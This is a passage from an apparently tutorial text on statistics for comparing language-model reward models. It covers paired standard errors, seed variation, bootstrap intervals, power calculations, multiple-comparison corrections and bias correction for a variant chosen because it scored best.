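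Repeated answers to the same problem are also not independent, so five runs on 500 problems do not provide 2,500 independent observations. A researcher should average the runs for each problem before calculating the standard error. Miller gives a similar example from MGSM, a benchmark with 250 math problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62.

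#### Training seeds

A training seed affects the order of the training data and other random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied only the seeds used to generate answers, so their figures do not measure variation between training runs.

A lucky training run may improve a model's results on many problems. Adding test problems gives a more precise estimate of that model's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the training method would work as well again. Suppose retraining typically changes each reward model's accuracy by one point. With 15% discordant items, the standard error of the 5.8-point gap would rise from 1.7 to 2.2 points, and z would fall from 3.4 to 2.6. The only way to reduce the error from variation between training runs is to retrain both models several times.

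#### Generators

The same reasoning applies to generators, but most papers use too few to estimate how much the gain varies between them. If a process reward model beats the baseline with all three generators in a study, a two-sided sign test that treats each generator as one observation gives a p-value of 0.25. Reporting the difference for each generator and limiting the claim to those generators is more informative. Pooling the problems across generators as if every result were independent would overstate the evidence.

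The computing setup can also change results. Hochlehnert and colleagues found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24 when they ran the same model on different computing clusters. They also found that a second model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Both systems should therefore be tested on the same hardware with the same evaluation code.

### What published error bars leave out

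An error bar is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies what varied. In the main best-of-N graph from Lightman and colleagues, the shaded bands show variation between random subsamples of the 1,860 solutions to each problem. The 500 problems and the trained reward models stay the same, so the bands show only how much the result depends on which solutions the generator produced.

Even for sampled solutions, the bands become less informative as N grows. Two random subsamples of 1,000 solutions from a pool of 1,860 share about 538 on average, so their results will differ less than results from two fresh sets of 1,000. The bands stop at N = 1,000, and the headline accuracies of 78.2% and 72.4% use all 1,860 solutions, which can be selected in only one way. The graph therefore doesn't show how uncertain these two figures are.

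In a separate experiment with smaller reward models, Lightman and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation over three seeds. The standard deviation reflects variation between seeds, which the main graph leaves out, but again not variation due to the choice of problems. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed across seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

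Gains reported without accounting for these sources of variation can disappear on retesting. OpenRS, a set of three small models trained by reinforcement learning, was reported to improve by 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models over ten runs, the models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they were trained from. None of the differences was significant. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, scored 37.0% and improved significantly across the benchmarks, so the stricter procedure could still detect a larger gain.

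Public rankings have a similar weakness. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found no significant difference in 391 of them, even before correcting for selection. The median z was 0.17. These models did not use process reward models, but the result shows that a higher rank may mean little without a paired test.

### Resampling problems and seeds together

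A bootstrap can include both problems and training seeds in one confidence interval. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to imitate repeating the study. The researcher first makes a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each problem and a column for each trained reward model, then follows these steps:

1. Draw n problems at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Use the same draw for every reward model.
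2. Draw the process reward models with replacement from the available seeds, and do the same separately for the outcome reward models.
3. Calculate the difference between the two average accuracies.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Drawing whole rows preserves the overlap between the two methods' errors, and drawing whole columns preserves the effect of a lucky or unlucky training run on many problems at once. If the two methods used matched pairs of seeds, for example to put the training data in the same order, the researcher should draw the two seeds in each pair together.

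The bootstrap substantially underestimates the variance between seeds when there are few of them. Resampling R seeds gives, on average, (R − 1)/R of the true variance, which is 20% too small with five seeds and a third too small with three. With one seed, every draw returns the same model, so the estimated variance between seeds is zero.

Resampling the candidate solutions in the same way is also unsafe. Drawing 64 solutions with replacement from a pool of 64 leaves only about 41 different ones, so the procedure would simulate best-of-41. Studying how results vary with the candidate solutions requires several separate pools, or one much larger pool to divide. The 1,860 solutions per problem in the study by Lightman and colleagues could supply 29 pools of 64.

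A formula gives a useful check. Average each method's results over seeds for every problem, and calculate the standard error of the differences across problems. Then calculate the variance of overall accuracy between seeds, s_P² for the process reward models and s_O² for the outcome reward models. With R seeds per method, the combined standard error is approximately:

SE = √(SE_problems² + (s_P² + s_O²)/R)

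This counts a small part of the random variation twice, so the resulting interval will be slightly too wide.

Suppose five process reward models, trained with different seeds, score 63.1%, 64.0%, 62.4%, 64.6% and 63.4% on 1,000 problems, and five outcome reward models score 61.2%, 62.5%, 61.9%, 60.8% and 62.6%. The average difference is 1.7 points. Variation between seeds alone gives a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.9, which excludes zero. If variation across problems adds a standard error of 1.0 point, the combined standard error is 1.1 points and the interval widens to −0.5 to 3.9. The data therefore do not rule out a difference of zero on new problems, even though all but one of the process reward models beat every outcome reward model.

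### Small benchmarks and power

Normal approximations become unreliable when a benchmark has few problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the outcome reward model solved 11 of the 30 AIME24 problems and the process reward model solved 7. If those 11 problems include all 7 that the process reward model solved, the paired formula gives a standard error of 6.2 points for the 13.3-point difference, so z is about 2.1 and the p-value is about 0.03. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, which is the chance that four fair coin tosses all come up the same way.

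Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this problem more generally in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples). They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 problems with known true accuracies, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. At 100 problems, nominal 95% intervals for a single model contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Normal and bootstrap intervals for paired comparisons also fell short on small sets, so the resampling procedure above is best used on benchmarks with at least several hundred problems.

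When a model gets every answer right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, runs from about 89% to 100% for a score of 30 out of 30. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a stated initial assumption about the accuracy. For two models tested on the same small set, they recommend a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between their results. They found that the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow for F1 scores on small sets. The paired standard error does not apply to ProcessBench's F1 score, because that score is not a simple average over problems.

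Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that normal approximations work with thousands of examples, but they decline to name a safe minimum. In a comparison of two systems, the number of discordant items (those that only one system gets right) matters more than the size of the benchmark. If only 2% of 500 problems are discordant, the test depends on ten items, and the exact version of the test is safer.

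A test can also be valid but too weak to be useful. Its power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With one run of each system and a 5% two-sided test, Miller's formula for the smallest difference that meets this target can be written in terms of d:

δ = √(7.85d/(n + 7.85))

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. The table gives the detectable difference for three benchmark sizes, ignoring variation between training seeds.

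| Problems | 5% discordant | 15% discordant | 37% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | None | 28 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 1,319 | 1.7 points | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |

With 30 problems and 15% discordant items, there are four or five discordant items on average. Significance on the exact test requires at least six, even when they all favor the same system. With 37% discordant items, it would require a somewhat larger difference than the 28 points shown. A benchmark of this size can't reliably detect gains of a few points, and a nonsignificant result on it is not evidence that two methods are equally good.

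The 1,000 test problems in the plan above are enough to detect a difference of 3.4 points between two trained models if 15% of the problems are discordant. Detecting two points would take about 2,900 problems, and one point nearly 12,000. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 problems. He uses a variance of 1/9, but the correlation and score variances he assumes imply 1/12, which would reduce the number to about 727.

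When no more problems are available, sampling several answers per problem can help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. The benefit depends on how much of the variation comes from sampling, which a researcher can estimate from a pilot run on development problems.

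## Correcting for a fixed list of comparisons

Most papers on process reward models contain many paired tests, so their risk of at least one false positive is higher than the 5% risk of a single test. A researcher who can list the comparisons in advance can bring the risk back down by applying a stricter standard to each one. How strict the standard must be depends on which comparisons are on the list.

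### Which comparisons belong in the family

A family of comparisons is the set of tests over which a researcher controls the error rate. It should include every comparison that could have supported the headline claim, whether or not the paper reports it. Suppose a paper claims that a process reward model beats majority voting, and tests this with three generators on two benchmarks. A win in any of the six combinations would have supported the claim, so the family has six members. If the researchers also tried two rules for combining step scores in each combination and reported only the better one, the family has twelve members.

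*Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a review for applied economists, recommends correcting whenever researchers give themselves several chances to reach one conclusion. This recommendation does not apply to claims that require every comparison to succeed. For example, to claim that a process reward model beats both an outcome reward model and majority voting, researchers need both tests to succeed. If each test is run at the 5% level, the risk of wrongly claiming both wins is still at most 5%.

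A family that includes only the reported comparisons is often too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing language models, ranked nine models and highlighted the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking. It had tested all 36 pairs, so it corrected for 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after that correction.

A family can also be larger than the claim requires. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) contains 24 ablations (repeats of the analysis with one component removed) and a sweep over 63 subsets of its indicators for each result. Its main claims rest on 16 results from two software backends, two models and four datasets, which it corrects together. This is reasonable if the researchers chose the 16 before seeing any results; otherwise, the other tests belong in the family too.

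Researchers can legitimately reduce the number of comparisons they must correct for by choosing among variants on development problems. If they compare 20 variants there and run only the winner on the test set, they have one test-set comparison to correct for.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by splitting the 5% equally among the m tests, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

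Suppose a process reward model scores higher than its baseline on seven benchmarks, and two-sided tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035, 0.041, 0.20 and 0.60. Without correction, five of the differences are significant. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/7, or 0.0071, and only the p-value of 0.004 is below it.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection with less strict thresholds:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
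2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, until the largest is compared with 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That difference and all those after it are not significant.

The thresholds can loosen because each correct rejection leaves fewer null hypotheses that could still be true. In the example, the p-value of 0.004 passes, but 0.011 is above 0.05/6 (0.0083), so the procedure stops with one significant difference. Holm's procedure always finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni's. Neither requires assumptions about how the tests are correlated, so Bonferroni's main remaining advantage is its simple confidence intervals.

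Both procedures need valid p-values. In *Multiple Testing*, Hemerik (2026) defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the chance of getting a value at or below any threshold c is at most c. McNemar's exact test gives valid p-values, but a normal approximation may not, and its error tends to be worst for the very small p-values needed to reach significance in a large family of comparisons.

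Whether the 29-problem gap between Lightman and colleagues' two reward models survives correction depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If their errors were independent, z would be 2.1 and the p-value 0.036, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025 for two comparisons. If exactly one model were right on 15% of the problems, z would be 3.4, and the result would survive correction for about 70 comparisons. The exact test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.0011, so the result would survive correction for only about 46.

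*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulates four equally good models answering 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of the simulated studies, and the Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4.2%. The paper also compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction.

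The number of significant differences also depends on whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided. A one-sided test checks only whether the process reward model is better, and when that model is ahead, the p-value is half the two-sided one. In the seven-benchmark example, switching to one-sided tests would raise the number of significant differences under Holm's procedure from one to three. Researchers should therefore choose which test to use before seeing results.

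### Benjamini–Hochberg

Someone screening 100 variants may be willing to accept a few false positives if most of the variants on the resulting list are truly better. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the differences declared real:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the kth smallest with k × 0.05/m.
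3. Find the largest k whose p-value meets its threshold. That difference and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them missed their own thresholds.

For the seven benchmarks, the first five thresholds are 0.0071, 0.0143, 0.0214, 0.0286 and 0.0357. The third p-value, 0.020, is the last one below its threshold, so three differences are significant.

The table gives adjusted p-values, which include the correction and can be compared directly with 0.05.

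| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.011 | 0.077 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| 0.020 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| 0.035 | 0.245 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| 0.041 | 0.287 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Holm correction never gives a larger p-value a smaller adjusted value, so different p-values can be tied after adjustment. This is why the three nonsignificant gaps in *evalci* all have a Holm-adjusted value of 0.065.

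The corrected columns support different claims. With Holm or Bonferroni, the author can say that the process reward model is better on the benchmark with a p-value of 0.004, using a method that has at most a 5% chance of producing any false claim. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the author can list three benchmarks. Over many such studies, false positives should make up at most 5% of the list on average, but this doesn't guarantee the result for any particular benchmark. The uncorrected count of five supports neither claim. Even if the two systems were equally accurate on all seven benchmarks, an average of 0.35 differences per study would pass the 0.05 threshold.

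As with a single test, none of these results shows that the systems are equally good on the remaining benchmarks.

Unlike Holm's procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg can make a difference significant just because easy benchmarks were added to the family. Suppose the author adds five benchmarks on which the process reward model wins with p-values below 0.0001. The family now has 12 members. The tenth smallest p-value is 0.041, which is below its threshold of 10 × 0.05/12, or 0.0417, so all five of the original differences with p-values below 0.05 become significant. Holm's procedure still finds only one of the original seven. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore better for choosing which variants to study further than for supporting a headline claim. Its guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated in a particular way.

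### Many variants against one baseline

When several variants are compared with the same baseline, the comparisons are correlated even if the variants' own scores are independent. Suppose each score, including the baseline's, has an independent error with variance σ². The difference between a variant and the baseline then has variance 2σ². Two such differences share only the baseline's error, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or one half.

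Real scores on the same problems are not independent. Yang and Chen give a formula for the correlation between differences when all the scores have the same variance:

r = (1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b)/(2 − 2ρ_b)

Here ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores, and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the baseline's. When the two correlations are equal, r is still one half. If ρ_w is 0.9 and ρ_b is 0.5, r is 0.9.

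An unusually low baseline score makes every variant look better. Suppose 20 variants are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, with independent errors. If the baseline scores two standard errors below its true accuracy, each variant has a 22% chance of appearing significantly better, so four or five of them probably will. If the baseline scores exactly its true accuracy, the chance is only 0.3% per variant. False wins therefore tend to come in groups, and a table in which many variants beat the same baseline contains much less independent evidence than it seems to.

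When 20 uncorrected two-sided tests share a baseline, their false positives tend to occur together in fewer studies. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 42%, compared with 64% for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap, so its threshold is stricter than necessary.

Dunnett's test, named after the statistician Charles Dunnett, does take it into account. The researcher calculates z for each of k variants, then declares a variant different from the baseline if its z is above c or below −c. The threshold c is the value that the largest of the k absolute z values would exceed only 5% of the time if no variant differed from the baseline. For comparisons that all have correlation r, this probability is:

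P(largest |z| > c) = 1 − E[(Φ((c − √r G)/√(1 − r)) − Φ((−c − √r G)/√(1 − r)))^k]

G is a standard normal variable for the luck shared by all the comparisons, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and E is the average over G. For a given value of G, the comparisons are independent, so the probability that all k stay between −c and c is the probability for one of them raised to the power k. Yang and Chen apply the same kind of formula to variants that a developer tried but did not disclose.

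With r at one half, the threshold for five variants is 2.51 instead of 2.58 under Bonferroni. For 20 variants, it is 2.91 instead of 3.02. These reductions are small, but they grow when the variants are similar. With 20 variants and r at 0.9, the threshold falls to about 2.5.

Dunnett's test suits a large benchmark where all the comparisons have about the same known correlation. It corrects the threshold for the shared baseline but doesn't make the estimated differences more precise. A researcher can make them more precise by averaging the baseline over more training runs than each variant gets. For k variants, a standard recommendation is √k times as many. With nine variants and three times as many baseline runs, the correlation due to training variation falls from one half to one quarter. The extra runs don't give the baseline more chances at a high score, because the researcher averages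 all the runs instead of choosing the best.

### Resampling problems to keep the correlation

Usually the correlations between variants are unknown and unequal. A max-statistic bootstrap avoids having to specify them, because it estimates the distribution of the largest z directly from the right and wrong answers. The version developed by Romano and Wolf works as follows:

1. Calculate each variant's average paired difference from the baseline and its z.
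2. Draw n problems at random with replacement, using the same draw for every variant.
3. For each variant, subtract the original average difference from the resampled one and divide by the resampled standard error. Subtracting the original difference produces results like those expected if the variant and baseline were equally accurate.
4. Record the largest absolute value among the variants.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold.
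6. Declare significant every variant whose original z exceeds the threshold in absolute value. Remove those variants and recalculate the threshold from the rest. Continue until no more variants pass.

Using the same resampled problems for every variant preserves the correlation between their results. If two variants succeed on nearly the same problems, their resampled differences rise and fall together, so including the second adds little to the largest value and hardly raises the threshold. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that gives each problem a random weight instead of redrawing the problems. It uses the same weight for that problem across all systems to preserve the correlation, and it requires researchers to fix the comparisons in advance.

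Westfall and Young's earlier procedure also uses the largest statistic, but it assumes subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses is the same whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. *Recent Developments in Inference* notes that Romano and Wolf's version does not need this assumption. *Simultaneous inference for linear mixed model parameters* (2019) distinguishes weak control of the family-wise error rate, which holds only if every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which holds whichever null hypotheses are true. Claiming that particular variants are better requires strong control, which is provided by the step-down procedure, with its repeated recalculation of the threshold in step 6.

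The guarantee holds only approximately, for large enough samples. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) stresses that the method depends on approximating the joint distribution of the test statistics well. A small benchmark may have too few discordant items for the bootstrap to approximate that distribution well.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction, on simulated results and real benchmark data. With real right-or-wrong scores on ten items, the Romano–Wolf procedure had a family-wise error rate of 7.8%. In simulations with 1,000 items, its rate was 4.9%, close to the 5% target, and Holm's was 3.8%. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 items or more, unless one of the systems has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers. In those cases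 and on smaller sets, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which refines Holm's by using logical links between hypotheses. For example, if A equals B and B equals C, A must equal C. When every comparison is with one baseline, there are no such links, so Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

The gain in power was small in these simulations. With right-or-wrong scores, averaged over all sample sizes, Romano–Wolf found the truly best system significantly different from every other system 22.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Holm and 21.0% for Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg reached 26.0% but does not control the family-wise error rate. Arawjo compared all pairs of 3 to 20 systems, so the gain could be larger when very similar variants are compared with one baseline. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), a guide to studies that measure many outcomes, recommends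 reporting Romano–Wolf results alongside Bonferroni's when possible. Readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the resampling.

Steps 2 to 5 resample only the problems, so if the baseline came from one unlucky training run, every variant would keep its advantage in every resample.

### Claims across several benchmarks

Papers often summarise a row of results by saying that a method wins "across benchmarks". This could mean that it wins on average, on at least one benchmark, on several, or on all of them, and each claim needs a different test.

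#### A gain on average

A claim about the average needs only one test, provided the author fixed the benchmarks and their weights in advance. If the B benchmarks have separate problems and equal weights, and the trained models are treated as fixed, the standard error of the average difference is √(SE₁² + … + SE_B²)/B. If the seven benchmarks in the example had equal standard errors, the z value for the average would be 5.2, with a p-value below 0.000001. The average gain would be clear, even though only one benchmark shows a significant gain after Holm's correction.

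Weighting benchmarks equally gives small ones a large influence on the uncertainty of the average. With the same share of discordant items, a set of 30 problems adds about 17 times as much variance to the average as a set of 500. In one family of models studied by Yang and Chen, GSM8K supplied 8.6% of the problems in a two-benchmark average but about 91% of its variance. An average gain can also hide losses on individual benchmarks, so authors should report the difference on each benchmark as well.

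#### A gain on at least one, on several, or on all

To claim a gain on at least one benchmark, the author can multiply the smallest p-value by the number of benchmarks. This gives 0.028 in the example, which supports the claim, but a gain on at least one benchmark is weak evidence that the method works generally.

To claim a gain on all seven, the author needs every p-value to be at most 0.05, but doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. The p-value of 0.60 rules out this claim. Even a method that is better on all seven would pass every test only 21% of the time if the tests were independent and each had 80% power.

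Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend a test for claims between these extremes. The partial-conjunction test, developed by Benjamini and Heller, asks whether one system is better than another on at least u of N datasets. Its null hypothesis is that the system is better on fewer than u. With p(u) as the uth smallest p-value, the Bonferroni form is:

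p = (N − u + 1) × p(u)

Fisher's form combines the N − u + 1 largest p-values:

p = P(χ² ≥ −2 × Σ ln p(i)), summed from i = u to N

χ² has a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. Both forms leave out the u − 1 smallest p-values, since a claim about u datasets must not rest on a few very strong results. To estimate the number of datasets with a gain, the researcher tests u = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and reports the last value before the first failure. In repeated use, this number exceeds the true one at most 5% of the time.

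Dror and colleagues use one-sided p-values. The table uses the two-sided values from the example, which are more cautious because the process reward model is ahead on all seven benchmarks.

| Better on at least | Bonferroni form | Fisher form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark | 0.028 | below 0.001 |
| 2 benchmarks | 0.066 | below 0.001 |
| 3 benchmarks | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 4 benchmarks | 0.140 | 0.027 |
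| 5 benchmarks | 0.140 | 0.10 |
| 6 benchmarks | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 7 benchmarks | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The Bonferroni form supports a gain on at least one benchmark and gives the same values as Holm's procedure, which also identifies the benchmark. For five benchmarks, the formula gives 0.123, but the value can't be lower than the one for four. Fisher's form supports a gain on at least four benchmarks but does not identify them, and picking the four with the smallest p-values would not control the risk of a false positive.

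The difference can be just as large with real data. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analyzing sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, with p-values below 0.05 on two. The Bonferroni form supported the conclusion that Mate was better on at least one kind of text, while Fisher's form supported at least five. The other five p-values were between 0.08 and 0.17. Each is weak evidence alone, but several values that low are unlikely to occur by chance on independent datasets.

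Fisher's form requires the tests to be independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no true differences, some of them correlated. Fisher's form wrongly found at least one gain in 23.4% of the simulations, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni form. Tests on benchmarks with no problems in common are independent when the claim is about two trained reward models, but not when it is about training methods, because one lucky training run can raise the scores on every benchmark. The Bonferroni form is safer for claims about training methods, and the p-values need to include variation between training runs.

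### The cost in power

A common objection to correction is that it makes researchers miss real improvements, and the loss of power is substantial. If a study has 80% power to detect a certain gain in a single test at the 5% level, a Bonferroni correction reduces that power to about 54% for seven comparisons and about 41% for 20. Many real gains from process reward models may be only a few points, so a researcher who corrects for everything could find no significant results.

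One reply is to separate primary from secondary claims, as in the plan above. The author tests the primary comparison at the full 5% level. If it succeeds, the author tests the secondary comparisons with Holm's procedure, also at 5%. If it fails, the secondary results are only suggestions for further work. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. If the primary null hypothesis is true, a false positive can occur only when the primary test succeeds, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it is false, only the secondary tests can produce a false positive, and Holm's procedure limits that risk to 5%.

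The seven-benchmark study could have made the average gain its primary claim, which would have passed easily. It could also have tested the benchmarks one by one at the 5% level, in an order chosen beforehand, and stopped at the first failure. That would find five gains if the benchmarks happened to run from smallest to largest p-value, but none if the one with a p-value of 0.60 came first. Choosing the order after seeing the results would bring back the multiple-comparisons problem.

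Adding problems also restores power, and the number needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons. To keep 80% power for the same gain, the researcher needs about 60% more problems for seven comparisons and 90% more for 20. With 1,000 problems, 15% of them discordant, the smallest detectable difference rises from 3.4 points for a single comparison to 4.7 points for 20. When new problems are scarce, accounting for the correlation between comparisons can recover some of the lost power. If 20 variants are similar enough that their comparisons have a correlation of 0.9, the resulting lower threshold raises power from 41% to about 63%.

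Critics also point out that the choice of family can seem arbitrary. A p-value of 0.011 is significant in a paper with two benchmarks but not in one with seven, even if the data behind it are identical, because seven benchmarks give more chances to find a gain. People can reasonably disagree about which comparisons belong in a family, and small differences in method can also change whether a result is significant. In the MMLU-Pro comparison, Mandujano Reyes found that one pair of models passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 in a paired test but missed it in another suitable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034.

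Confidence intervals make such results less dependent on a cut-off. A set of simultaneous intervals has a 95% chance of containing all the true differences. For each comparison, the interval is the measured difference plus or minus c standard errors, with c taken from Bonferroni, Dunnett or the first round of the max-statistic bootstrap. If 15% of items are discordant, the 5.8-point gap reported by Lightman and colleagues has an ordinary interval of 2.4 to 9.2 points. If it were one of 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni interval would be 0.6 to 11.0. The gain would still be significant, but the true gain might be too small to justify the cost of step labels.

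For benchmarks with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends simultaneous intervals with the Šidák correction, which replaces 0.05/m with the slightly larger 1 − 0.95^(1/m). Bootstrap intervals based on the largest statistic were unreliable on right-or-wrong scores for benchmarks this small. Some researchers would drop significance tests or even p-values, but Hemerik notes that many statisticians consider dropping p-values excessive, since a large estimated effect from a small sample is highly dubious. A paper can report the uncorrected p-values and the full list of comparisons alongside the intervals, so that readers who would correct for a different set of comparisons can do so.

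## Correcting the score of a variant chosen because it scored best

Corrections for a fixed list of comparisons limit the risk of declaring a false win, but the winning score is still biased upward by the winner's curse. The size of this bias depends on the number of variants, the number of problems, and how often the variants succeed on different problems.

### How large the bias is

Suppose K variants all have the same true accuracy. Each measured accuracy has a standard error s, and the scores of any two variants have correlation r. The luck in each score then has two parts. One part is common to all the variants, for example because the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy problems. It raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't affect which variant wins, and it averages zero over many benchmarks. The other part is specific to each variant and has a standard deviation of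 s√(1 − r). The winner is the variant for which this second part is largest, so on average the best score overstates the winner's true accuracy by about

s × √(1 − r) × e(K)

Here e(K) is the expected value of the largest of K independent standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

With 500 problems and 75% accuracy, s is 1.94 percentage points. The best of 20 equally good variants will therefore score about 3.6 points too high if their scores are independent, and about 1.6 points too high if r is 0.8. The table gives the inflation in percentage points for other cases with the same accuracy and number of problems.

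| Variants | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Going from 20 variants to 100 increases the inflation by only about a third, so a rough count of the attempts is enough. The correlation between variants matters more, but researchers can avoid estimating it directly by counting discordant problems. If d is the typical discordant share for a pair of variants, the inflation on n problems is e(K) × √(d/(2n)). For 20 variants and a discordant share of 7.5% on 500 problems, this again gives 1.6 points.

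The winner's lead over a fixed baseline is inflated by as much as its score. If the researcher also chose the baseline as the best of several, the two biases partly cancel. With r at 0.8, the best of 20 process reward models gains about 1.6 points from luck and the best of five outcome reward models gains about 1.0, so the lead is about 0.6 points too large.

Real differences in quality reduce the bias, because luck then has less influence on which variant wins. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models with independent results on 500 problems. When the true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the winning score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When they were 50% and 60%, the bias was less than 0.01 points. The formula treats all the variants as equally good, so it works best when they are nearly equal and overestimates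 the bias when one is clearly ahead.

The formula also accounts only for luck in which problems the benchmark contains. If the variants come from different training runs, the winner may also have had a lucky seed, an advantage that won't recur on retraining. Suppose seeds change true accuracy by a standard deviation of one point, in addition to the 0.87 points of variant-specific luck at r = 0.8. The best score from 20 runs will then overstate the method's usual accuracy by about 2.5 points. Testing the winner on new problems would remove about 1.1 of these points, but removing the other 1.4 would require retraining.

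### When results for every variant are available

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing the winner on one half of the problems and reporting its score on the other half. The reported score has no selection bias, but it is less precise. At 75% accuracy, going from 500 problems to 250 raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points. The researcher is also less likely to pick the best variant with only 250 problems. The split must be fixed in advance, since trying several splits and reporting the most favorable one would bring the bias back.

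Averaging over many random splits makes better use of the data. For each split, the researcher picks the winner on one half and records how far its score falls on the other. The average fall estimates the selection bias on a benchmark half the size. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so multiplying the average fall by √(1/2) estimates the bias on the full benchmark. The researcher then subtracts this estimate from the winner's score on all the problems.

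#### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias by resampling instead. Their method requires a table of results with a row for each of the N problems and a column for each variant, including those that were not chosen.

1. Draw m problems at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N. Use the same draw for every variant.
2. Find the variant with the best score on the resample.
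3. Subtract that variant's score on all N problems from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this B times, for example 5,000, and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the winning score on the full benchmark.

As a formula, the correction is

b = √(m/N) × (1/B) × Σ (T*_w − T_w), summed over the B resamples

where w is the variant that wins a given resample, T*_w is its score on that resample, and T_w is its score on all N problems. Each resample repeats the selection under conditions where the researcher knows the answer, because the full benchmark acts as the true population. The factor √(m/N) is needed because a smaller set of problems produces more luck. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500. If the winners of the resamples score 1.5 points above their full-benchmark scores on average, the correction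 is 0.73 × 1.5, or 1.1 points.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw N problems each time. That works poorly when several variants are equally good, because their scores on the original benchmark differ by luck. The ordinary bootstrap treats those gaps as real differences in quality, so the original winner wins too many of the resamples and the estimated bias is too small. In smaller resamples, the random variation is larger than the original gaps, so wins are spread more evenly among the equally good variants, as they would be on new benchmarks.

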